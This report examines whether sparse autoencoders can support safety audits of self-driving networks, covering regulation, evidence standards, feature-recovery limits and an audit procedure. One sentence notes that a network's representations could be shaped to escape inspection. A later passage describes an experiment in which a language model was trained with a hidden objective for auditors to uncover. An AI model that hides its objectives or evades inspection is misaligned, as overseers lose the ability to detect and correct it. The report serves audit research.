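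The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations legal notice (2026), the treaty's parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. Countries in the 1998 agreement must each start their own process. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a country can adopt all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it can't.

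Under these rules, manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, a data recorder and continuous monitoring after launch. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. None of these duties concerns what happens inside the network. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. In session reports reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group likewise described less reliance on strict pass/fail tests.

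A manufacturer could still put sparse features in the safety case, but the approval authority would have little to judge them by. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a working group on AI was proposed partly because authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. The group's reference document is unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* records a request for more time, until June 2027. Separate guidance on the driving rules, which should cover evidence, was also still a draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group expects to amend the rules at least twice, with final proposals due by January 2029, so standards for this kind of evidence could still be added.

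The EU AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to their own legislation. It requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but this duty does not apply directly to products covered by EU vehicle-approval law. The European Commission only has to take it into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, is older than the Act. Even where the transparency duty applies, a provider could probably meet it with clear instructions and test results, without explaining how the network works internally.

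Aviation guidance comes closer to requiring explainability than anything in the vehicle rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that treats explainability as a separate subject. Under this guidance, applicants should identify who needs an explanation, such as a pilot, an engineer or an accident investigator, and then choose methods that meet those needs. However, the guidance is not binding, and it covers systems that assist or work with people, not fully autonomous ones. An applicant could also follow it without listing every feature in the network.

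The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a medical device is safe and effective, but it doesn't generally require the device to be interpretable. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles that encourage manufacturers to explain a device's logic where they can. American law also exempts some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, which is the closest medical counterpart to a network that drives from camera images.

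### Three claims an auditor might make

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a driving network, an SAE and a set of labelled latents. The auditor might hope to conclude that:

- the network uses a particular cue, such as a car ahead when it judges a traffic light;
- the network uses no unsafe cue;
- the list of features is complete.

An auditor needs two kinds of evidence to show that a network uses a cue. The first comes from changing the latent while holding everything else fixed. The output should move as the label predicts in scenes not used to choose the latent, and changing other equally active latents should have less effect. The second comes from editing the cue in the image, for example by removing the car and leaving the light. Both are needed because the latent edit shows only that later layers respond to a direction, whose label could be wrong, while the image edit shows that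 the car matters but not that it matters through this latent.

This evidence is valid even if the SAE missed most of the network's features, because the auditor tests the real network and needs to find only one cue. An edit that doesn't change the network's output is much less informative. The network may still use the cue, because other latents or the SAE's reconstruction error may carry the same information.

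To conclude that a network uses no unsafe cue, an auditor would have to find every cue it uses and show that it uses each one safely in all conditions. The auditor also can't tell from the features alone which cues are unsafe. For example, a queue of cars is useful evidence that a light is red, and relying on it is dangerous only when the light itself is visible.

A narrower claim is easier to test. To check whether a planner needs a car ahead to stop at a red light, the auditor can take scenes with both, remove the car and see whether the planner still stops. If it stops in all n scenes, and the scenes come from independent drives, the failure rate on such scenes is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. With 300 scenes, the upper bound is about 1 percent. The auditor doesn't need an SAE to run this test, though may have got the idea for it from one.

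A complete list of a network's features requires a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that recovers every one, and nobody can measure recovery without knowing how many features the network has. The usual scores measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how good its existing latents are, so missing latents don't lower the average interpretability score. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores may be necessary but are not sufficient evidence of a meaningful decomposition.

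One could try to estimate the total number of features the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Paulo and Belrose found that 42 percent of the latents matched between two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each. If each SAE were a random sample from a fixed list of features, the list would have about 33,000 / 0.42 entries, or nearly 80,000.

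That estimate is too low if some features are easier to find than others. Frequent features are much easier to find, so both SAEs keep finding them and missing the same rare ones. The estimate is too high if many unmatched latents are fragments of features. An auditor could use the calculation as a warning that a list is incomplete, but couldn't conclude from a high overlap that nothing is missing. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and a claim that there are no unsafe cues would be such a guarantee.

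### Five rare hazards

Suppose a driving network has a separate feature for each of five rare hazards, such as a mattress on the carriageway or a child stepping out from behind a van. The best SAE in the artificial-data test recovered 43 percent of the true features when some were far more common than others. If an SAE finds each hazard with that probability, independently of the others, then

probability of missing at least one = 1 − 0.43⁵ = 0.985

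On average, the SAE finds about two of the five. It finds none of them about 6 percent of the time.

The SAE has at least a 57 percent chance of missing one or more of the five hazards, whether or not its misses are independent, because it has a 57 percent chance of missing the mattress. If the misses are independent, it would need to find each hazard with a probability of about 99 percent to have a 95 percent chance of finding all five.

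The recovery rate for rare hazards may also be below 43 percent, because that figure is an average over common and rare features. Korznikov and colleagues drew feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000. If TopK had recovered exactly the most common 43 percent of features, its cut-off would have been about 1 in 1,100 activations. For the designs that recovered around 8 percent, it would have been about 1 in 35. The real cut-offs were less sharp, but a hazard that appears once in 10,000 activations would be much rarer than either cut-off.

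The training loss explains much of this. A feature active once in 100,000 activations contributes a hundredth as much squared error as an equally strong feature active once in 1,000. Describing a common feature in finer detail therefore usually reduces the loss more than adding a latent for a rare one. The SAE also has few examples of the rare feature to learn from, and in driving data those may all come from the same drive.

 

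The network may have no feature for a hazard, because ordinary training rarely rewards it for learning one. The SAE would then correctly find no such feature, but that result would not make the car any safer.

The 43 percent comes from artificial data, and nobody knows the figure for a driving network. It could be higher for hazards that the network represents strongly. A missing latent for mattresses may also be harmless if the network brakes for them because it detects a "large object in lane". The calculation shows how quickly a claim of completeness becomes unreliable, but it doesn't estimate how often real audits miss something.

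### A defensible procedure

An auditor who accepts these limits can still do useful work:

1. Write down the claim, and the result that would refute it, before looking at the latents.
2. Hold out whole drives for the final tests, so that near-identical frames don't end up in both sets.
3. Train the SAE from several random seeds, alongside versions with random parts and an SAE on a randomised copy of the network. Report the gap on each score, and which latents recur.
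4. Put the reconstruction into the network and let it drive. Report the results for each kind of scene as well as the average.
5. Change the latents in the held-out drives, both singly and in related groups, and compare them with equally active controls.
6. Report what the SAE leaves unexplained, and whether the network uses it.

The comparison with random baselines takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE. At that rate, running five seeds each of a trained SAE and its three restricted versions would take 20 runs, or ten days on one GPU.

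Motzkus and Bernhard offer a check for memorised drives. They hold out whole driving logs and train simple classifiers on the SAE's latents, including one that tries to identify the recording a scene came from. Their combined score is

score = 0.5 × (command accuracy) + 0.5 × (speed and acceleration fit) − 0.2 × (excess accuracy at identifying the recording)

Here command accuracy is an F1 score, and the excess is measured against random guessing. The penalty for memorisation is small. An SAE that predicted the car's state perfectly but also identified every recording would still score about 0.8, so an auditor should report the memorisation figure separately.

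The auditor should test the remainder e = h − ĥ separately by running the network on the average activation plus e, without the SAE's reconstruction. If the car still brakes for pedestrians, the remainder carries information about them that no latent accounts for. A linear probe trained on e could also check for each named hazard, although a positive result would show only that the information is present.

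A careful finding might read: "In held-out scenes from 60 drives, removing the car-ahead latents changed the traffic-light score more than removing any of 20 equally active control groups. A probe can still detect cars in the remainder. The test does not support any conclusion about other cues." This result is modest, but an engineer could act on it. However, someone could shape a network's representations to escape this kind of inspection.

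### When the decomposition fails

If a trained SAE barely outperforms its random baselines, or the car drives badly when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the network's original activations, the auditor has learned little about whether the network is dangerous. The developer still has several options.

Retraining with different settings might produce clearer features, but no published result shows how to do this for driving networks, and models that are sparse by design are still far too inefficient. The retrained network would also need to be tested again. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises UN guidance that AI updates should not significantly change a certified function without recertification.

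Linear probes take less compute and don't need a sparse code. But a probe covers only hazards that someone has labeled, and it may detect information that the network doesn't use. The developer also has to intervene on the network to show that the information affects the driving.

Behavioural testing measures what matters most, but ruling out rare failures takes a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than American drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Simulation is much faster, but its designers can simulate only the hazards they think of.

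Monitoring the network while it drives can catch some failures that testing did not reveal. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm when the SAE's reconstruction error is unusually large, which might mean that the scene is unfamiliar. False alarms limit this approach, because at 10 frames a second, a monitor that is wrong on 1 frame in 10,000 raises one about every 17 minutes. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm, and stopping on a motorway may be worse than carrying on. A separate system, such as the emergency braking in the Motional robotaxi, is valuable because it can work even if the planner has failed to detect the cyclist.

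Restricting use is the bluntest option and probably the most dependable. A shuttle that runs at 20 kilometres an hour on a closed site can do less damage, whatever its network has learned. But the restriction works only if the vehicle can detect when it has left the permitted conditions, such as when fog comes down. Some risk also remains within those conditions, because a child can still run in front of the shuttle on a closed site.

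### The dispute over practical value

The best-known case against SAEs comes from a March 2025 report by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, then tested them on different kinds of requests, including attempts to trick the model. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers limited to a few SAE latents did clearly worse on those requests, and a single latent was not enough even for the training data. Training new SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. As a result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

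Korznikov and colleagues cite several other groups that reached similar conclusions. In a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, for example, simpler methods beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering a model's text. An auditor who already knows which hazard to look for and has labelled examples therefore has good reason to start with a linear probe.

Some of the criticism depended on how researchers chose the latents. Dana Arad and colleagues reported in 2025 that the latents that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make the model express it. When they selected latents by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and worked nearly as well as methods trained on labelled examples. This weakens the negative results on steering, but not those on detection. It also supports the advice to test a latent's effect before relying on its label.

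In a broader reply the same year, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the negative results mostly concern acting on concepts researchers already know, whereas SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody has named. Auditors can't train a probe for a shortcut they don't suspect. The DeepMind team's own experience partly fits this argument, since the team found SAEs useful for spotting problems in datasets.

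An experiment at Anthropic provides some evidence that audits using SAEs can discover a model's hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with such an objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests, failed. The successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, so we can't tell from their results how much the SAEs contributed.

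A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reveals one unsuspected shortcut is useful to an auditor, even if it misses ten others. But because it can miss shortcuts, the auditor can't treat the absence of further discoveries as reassurance. In driving, an SAE can supply leads such as the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score.

In a fair test, the organisers would plant known faults in a driving network and give it to two groups of auditors with equal time and computing power. One group would use sparse autoencoders, and the other would use probes and behavioural tests. The organisers could then count the faults each group found, its false alarms and, above all, the rare faults that both groups missed.
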